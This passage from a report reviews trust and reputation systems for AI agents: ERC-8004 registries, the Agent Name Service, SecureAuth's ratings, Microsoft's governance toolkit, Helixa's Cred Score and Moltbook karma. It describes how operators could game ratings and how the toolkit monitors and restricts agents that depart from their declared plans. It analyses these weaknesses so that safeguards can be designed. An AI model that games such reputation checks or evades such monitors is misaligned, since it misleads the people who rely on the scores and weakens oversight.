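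Limits on each reviewer would also help, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But the limits would need to apply to groups of linked wallets, or a reviewer could evade them by using many wallets. The researchers also want to extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet funded by the same source as the owner's.

Requiring evidence of payment would probably make the biggest difference, and would be the hardest change to get right. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the protocol check that the reviewer paid the agent's registered wallet before leaving a rating. On Base, however, nearly all the x402 payments that reviewers cited had gone to a shared escrow account, so this check would reject even genuine ones. The protocol would need a way to trace payments through escrow. Dishonest operators could still pass the check by paying their own agents, and would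 lose only the fees.

A strict rule would also leave the registry almost empty at first, since so few existing ratings have any evidence. OB-David worried that asking for verified interactions might drive away real participants. For a transitional period, the researchers suggest reporting how many ratings are backed by evidence. This would avoid these problems and give the importer useful information immediately.

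Xiong and colleagues did not build or test any of these repairs, and no revision that adopts them appears to have been published.

### The registry for independent checks

The Validation Registry might eventually supply some of the missing evidence. It would record the result of a check on one job, as a number from 0 to 100, instead of collecting opinions. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or use cryptographic proofs or secure hardware to confirm that the right program ran.

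Sources differ on whether this registry is available. Quicknode's website presents it alongside the other two, and ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* describes all three as deployed and working. But ChaosChain's deployment is on Sepolia, a test network where the currency has no value. Xiong and colleagues saw no Validation Registry on any main blockchain up to 13 May. A developer later asked in the discussion thread for comments from people "working on Validation Registry revisions". Working code probably exists, but the designers have not settled on a version for real use.

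A test by one builder, AgentChain, shows how the registry might work. AgentChain has published a connection to the registry on Base's test network. Anyone who doubts the result of a computing job has at least 24 hours to challenge it, and a step-by-step procedure then narrows the disagreement to a single operation. A worker found to be dishonest loses a deposit and receives a 0 in both the Validation Registry and the Reputation Registry.

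That suits a computation that someone can repeat exactly, but it suits a payments agent less well. A validator cannot repeat forty bank transfers to see whether they arrive, so it would have to ask the bank or the suppliers. Under the October draft, the agent's own operator also requests the check and chooses who carries it out. A dishonest operator could choose a friend, so the importer would need to know which validators to trust before using their results.

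## What do other deployed systems record, compute or pass on?

Several companies already offer products that they say provide trust for AI agents. The importer could use most of them to find out who runs a payments agent or how secure its software is. A few products score what agents do, but these scores mostly don't measure how well the agents served their customers.

### Descriptions, names and passports

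An A2A Agent Card is a description of an agent that its publisher posts for other agents to read. *A2A agent cards*, on specification.website, lists the fields in the current version.

| | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Name, description, version, connection addresses and protocols, capabilities, input formats, output formats, skills |
| Optional | Provider, documentation address, login methods, signatures, icon |

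None of these fields is for completed jobs, failures or complaints. The version documented in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* also lets publishers list extensions to the protocol. Someone could design an extension that carries a track record, but the importer would still see only what the publisher chose to include.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) provides better evidence of who runs an agent. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case much like the importer's. A company wants its payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The payment agent must first check that the other agent really belongs to the supplier. An impostor could register a similar web domain and get an ordinary security certificate for it, because the certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain.

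Under ANS, an operator registers its agent at a domain. A registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain and issues two certificates, one for the domain and one for that version of the agent. It then enters the registration in a log designed to expose any later change or deletion. The operator must register a new version whenever it changes the agent's software or capabilities, and each new entry links to the version it replaced.

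This would help when a long record hides a recent change. A scoring service could keep one history for the domain and still separate the jobs each version did. An operator can also give its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations, which would let the service combine the records of all the operator's agents. But the code is optional, so an operator with a bad record could leave it out and buy a new domain, often for less than $49, the price a new name had to reach in the earlier example to make honesty worthwhile.

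ANS also relies on operators to declare their changes. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, claims that businesses can use ANS to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard. The April 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues supports only the weaker claim that ANS proves which version the operator declared and when. The draft's monitors compare the agent's domain records and description file with the log but don't inspect the running software. The draft lists proof of what is running as future work. If the payments agent's operator switched to a cheaper model without registering the change, its certificates would stay valid.

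The draft's verification tiers are also easy to misread, because they describe only how thoroughly a client checked an agent's identity. A client that checks just the ordinary certificate has verified the agent at Bronze, and one that also checks the domain records and the log has verified it at Gold. A thief with a properly registered agent could therefore pass at Gold.

Courtney and colleagues leave assessing conduct to separate "Trust Index" providers, which would collect transaction records, settlement rates and dispute flags and issue signed scores. GoDaddy describes how client agents could use such scores to reject an agent as soon as its success rate collapsed. This describes how the system should work, and there seems to be no published evidence from a live one. Some of the planned inputs are unrelated to conduct. For example, an operator could raise its agent's identity score by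 getting a certificate that requires stricter checks on the organisation.

At least one other company uses ANS to check identity. MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS* explains how customers of its software platform can verify an agent's domain through GoDaddy. The platform uses the result to indicate whether the agent is "trusted and verified". An importer could easily mistake that label for a judgement of the agent's work.

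DigiCert, which sells security certificates, offers an "AI Agent Passport". According to DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview*, the passport binds an agent's identity to its policies, capabilities and authorised human owner. This could help the importer find someone to hold responsible if a payment went missing, but none of those items would show whether the agent had lost anyone's money before.

### Security ratings

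SecureAuth (2026), an identity security company, opened its Agent Trust Registry on 29 April 2026. Anyone can look up widely used business agents for free and see a trust score, governance information and advice on using them safely. A copy of the registry's home page, SecureAuth's *The Control Layer for Enterprise AI Agents*, lists 159 agents and explains that risk levels depend on an agent's posture (how well it is secured) and its exposure (how much it can reach through its tools and data).

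| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong posture | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Weak posture | High risk | Very high risk |

SecureAuth's score seems to be mainly a security review of a product. The launch announcement describes an evaluation against a security framework, and according to the small print on the home page, scores reflect SecureAuth's criteria and the information available at the time. SecureAuth says the score comes from its own "continuous profiling" and not from what vendors report about themselves, and this profiling might include watching agents at work. Neither the announcement nor the home page gives the inputs or their weights, for which SecureAuth refers readers to a separate methodology.

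The registry lists products such as Claude Code and Salesforce Agentforce, so two payments agents built on the same product would presumably share a rating even if one had stolen from its customers. SecureAuth also sells software to control the risks it rates, which gives it a commercial reason to find them. It says its scores are not endorsements or certifications.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* sets out a similar rating, which covers how easily an attacker could compromise an agent, how much damage the agent could then do, and how much its defences reduce the risk. Either rating might help the importer avoid an agent that a malicious invoice could hijack, but wouldn't help it find one that pays suppliers on time.

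### Microsoft's scores for a company's own agents

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit scores agents' conduct. Companies use this open-source software to control their agents, and it checks each action before the agent carries it out. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that the toolkit also gives agents cryptographic identities and trust scores from 0 to 1,000.

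An agent can lose points by departing from its plan. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a coordinating agent declares that it will read an account balance and transfer no more than 1,000. If it tries anything else, the toolkit can block the action, only log it, or let it proceed while lowering the agent's score and sending an alert, depending on the company's settings. Microsoft says the score also falls over time if the agent produces no positive signals.

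The score can then affect what the agent may do. A Japanese introduction to the toolkit, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, gives these levels:

| Score | Access |
|---|---|
| 900 or more | Full access |
| 700–899 | Standard operations |
| 500–699 | Limited operations |
| Below 500 | Approval required |

The software comes close to what Hu and colleagues want because it monitors agents and restricts those that misbehave. But an agent can keep to its plan and still do the job badly. A payments agent that planned to pay the wrong account and did so would presumably lose no points for departing from its plan.

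It is unclear whether scores can be shared outside the company that computes them. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent requires another agent to score at least 700 before dealing with it, but both agents may belong to the same company. Even if the payments agent's operator could send the agent's score to the importer, the importer would have little reason to believe it without an independent check, because the operator would have chosen the settings and scored its own agent.

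### Helixa's Cred Score

Helixa registers agents on the Base blockchain and gives each a Cred Score from 0 to 100. Open Skill Index's *Helixa* reproduces Helixa's instructions for agents, including the score weights adopted on 27 February 2026.

| Component | Weight | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 25% | More transactions on Base, and more recent ones |
| Verification | 15% | A wallet sign-in and verified X, GitHub and Farcaster accounts |
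| External activity | 10% | GitHub commits and completed tasks |
| Coinbase | 10% | An attestation from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase |
| Age | 10% | More days since registration |
| Traits | 10% | More traits, and more varied ones |
| Registration method | 10% | The agent registers itself |
| Narrative | 5% | A complete origin story, mission, "lore" and manifesto |
| Non-transferability | 5% | The owner cannot transfer the agent's token |

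Suppose a new payments agent registers itself, makes its token non-transferable and gets full marks for verification, the Coinbase attestation, traits and narrative. It would have 55 points before making a transaction or doing a job. That puts it in the "qualified" tier, which Helixa describes as "active with verified presence". Completed tasks count only towards the external activity score, so an agent that had never completed one could still reach at least 90 points.

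The score's components don't include failures or complaints. If the agent stole $5,000 from the importer, nothing in the published weights would lower its score. Its operator could also register it again for $1, although the agent would lose its points for activity and age and might need new accounts to verify.

The Cred Score is some evidence of identity and effort. Verified accounts and a Coinbase attestation probably make it harder to register thousands of fake agents, and a non-transferable token makes it harder to sell a good record. But these account for only 30 of the 100 points, and an owner can earn 15 points by writing a story and adding traits such as "fast-learner", Helixa's own example.

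Anyone can look up a Cred Score, and Helixa makes this easy for other software. The registration data in Quicknode's *Agent #35496* includes a score of 40, the tier "marginal" and an address from which a program can fetch the details. Another platform could check an agent's age and transactions on the blockchain, but for some other components of the score it would have to trust Helixa or do its own research.

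No buyer or marketplace has publicly reported relying on the Cred Score to choose an agent, as far as the available documentation shows. Two websites that list Helixa's agents display scores of their own. Quicknode's *Agent #18033* gives the components and weights for an agent called Axiom:

0.5882 × 58 (feedback) + 0.2353 × 17 (Sybil component) + 0.1765 × 100 (reliability) ≈ 56

The feedback component uses only two of Axiom's twelve ratings, apparently both from the same reviewer. Quicknode excluded the other ten because their tags were not on its approved list or their values were out of range. This filtering avoids the meaningless averages that ERC-8004 can produce, but more than half of the score then depends on one reviewer's opinion.

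The other website, RNWY, gives a different agent 50 points out of 95. That agent has one review, and according to RNWY's *Cheryl*, the reviewer's wallet was 13 days old at the time. RNWY displays the wallet's age and labels the agent's history "limited", so a careful buyer can see how little evidence supports the score.

### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, lets an agent carry its karma score to other services. According to a guide from AgentBets, a website about agents that trade in prediction markets, the agent creates an identity token that lasts for an hour and shows it to the outside service. The service sends the token to Moltbook, which returns the agent's name, karma, number of posts and registration date, and whether a person has claimed the agent.

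A person claims an agent by posting a code on X, so the outside service also gets some evidence that somebody is responsible for the agent. The service gets the karma directly from Moltbook, so the agent cannot alter it or show an old figure.

However, karma comes from other users' votes on an agent's posts and comments. Chard and colleagues found almost no relationship between an agent's karma and the quality of its comments, as judged by a language model. Tunguz found that a tiny fraction of posts receive nearly all the upvotes, so a few popular posts could account for much of the difference in karma between two agents.

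AgentBets advises trading agents to build karma by posting about market opportunities after they have traded on them. An agent that does this has a financial interest in persuading its readers, who might upvote its posts for being persuasive rather than correct.

An agent's early karma on Moltbook may not reflect its own conduct. Fortune (2026) reported in February that researchers at the security company Wiz had found API keys visible to anyone who inspected Moltbook's page source. An agent's key is its permanent credential, so anyone who copied it could probably have posted under the agent's name. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours, according to AgentBets. There is no evidence of how many people used the keys.

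The AgentBets guide gives a hypothetical example of a data provider that requires 500 karma for live data and 2,000 for historical data. It names no service that uses karma this way.

### Marketplace listings and promises of portability

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, packages of instructions that people add to their agents. Its listings show how often people have installed a skill and what security scans found. The listing for *moltbook*, a skill for using Moltbook, showed no installs. One scanner flagged it as suspicious, and another rated it benign with "high confidence". These scans could help an operator avoid dangerous instructions, but they don't cover the work of agents that use the skill.

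Other developers promise scores that work across many platforms. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* describes a standard that would combine inputs from marketplaces, benchmarks, payments and verification services. It would give stale data less weight and let any registry recompute the result, and the page claims that scores "travel with the agent". A score that anyone can recompute would be better than one a vendor calculates privately, but the inputs could still be false. The page also marks the lists of inputs as "in progress".

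Open Skill Index's *MoltAuth* describes a login system that gives agents a trust score and a reputation that "carries across all apps", meaning the Molt Apps that share this login. That would help an agent moving between those apps, but it is much narrower than a reputation the importer could check wherever it hires.

### The systems against the four tests

No independent study appears to have tested whether SecureAuth's, Microsoft's or Helixa's scores predict how agents will behave. The table compares these systems with the main identity schemes, Moltbook and ClawHub. It leaves out the MCP registry, "Know Your Agent" products, the card networks' schemes for shopping agents, and marketplaces where customers rate the agents they hire, any of which might record more.

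| System | Record: what agents did and how it turned out | Signal: usable by a stranger | Transport: to another platform, in a form it can check | Reliance: by an unrelated party choosing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card | No field for it | No | Carries only the publisher's description, which may be signed | No reputation to rely on |
| Agent Name Service | Registrations and version changes, but not jobs | Left to separate providers | Yes, for identity | MuleSoft uses the identity check; for reputation, not documented |
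| SecureAuth registry | Mainly a security review of each product | Public score and risk level | Public website, but the underlying evidence is hard to check | Not documented |
| Microsoft toolkit | Actions by a company's own agents | Score from 0 to 1,000, for use inside the company | Unclear | Not documented |
| Helixa Cred Score | Transactions, accounts and profile details; completed tasks play a small part | Public score from 0 to 100 | Yes, though only some of the inputs are easy to check | Not documented |
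| Moltbook karma | Posts and votes, but not jobs | Karma total | Yes, through a one-hour identity token | Hypothetical examples only |
| ClawHub listings | Installs and security scans of skills | Scan results for a skill, not an agent | Not documented | Not documented |
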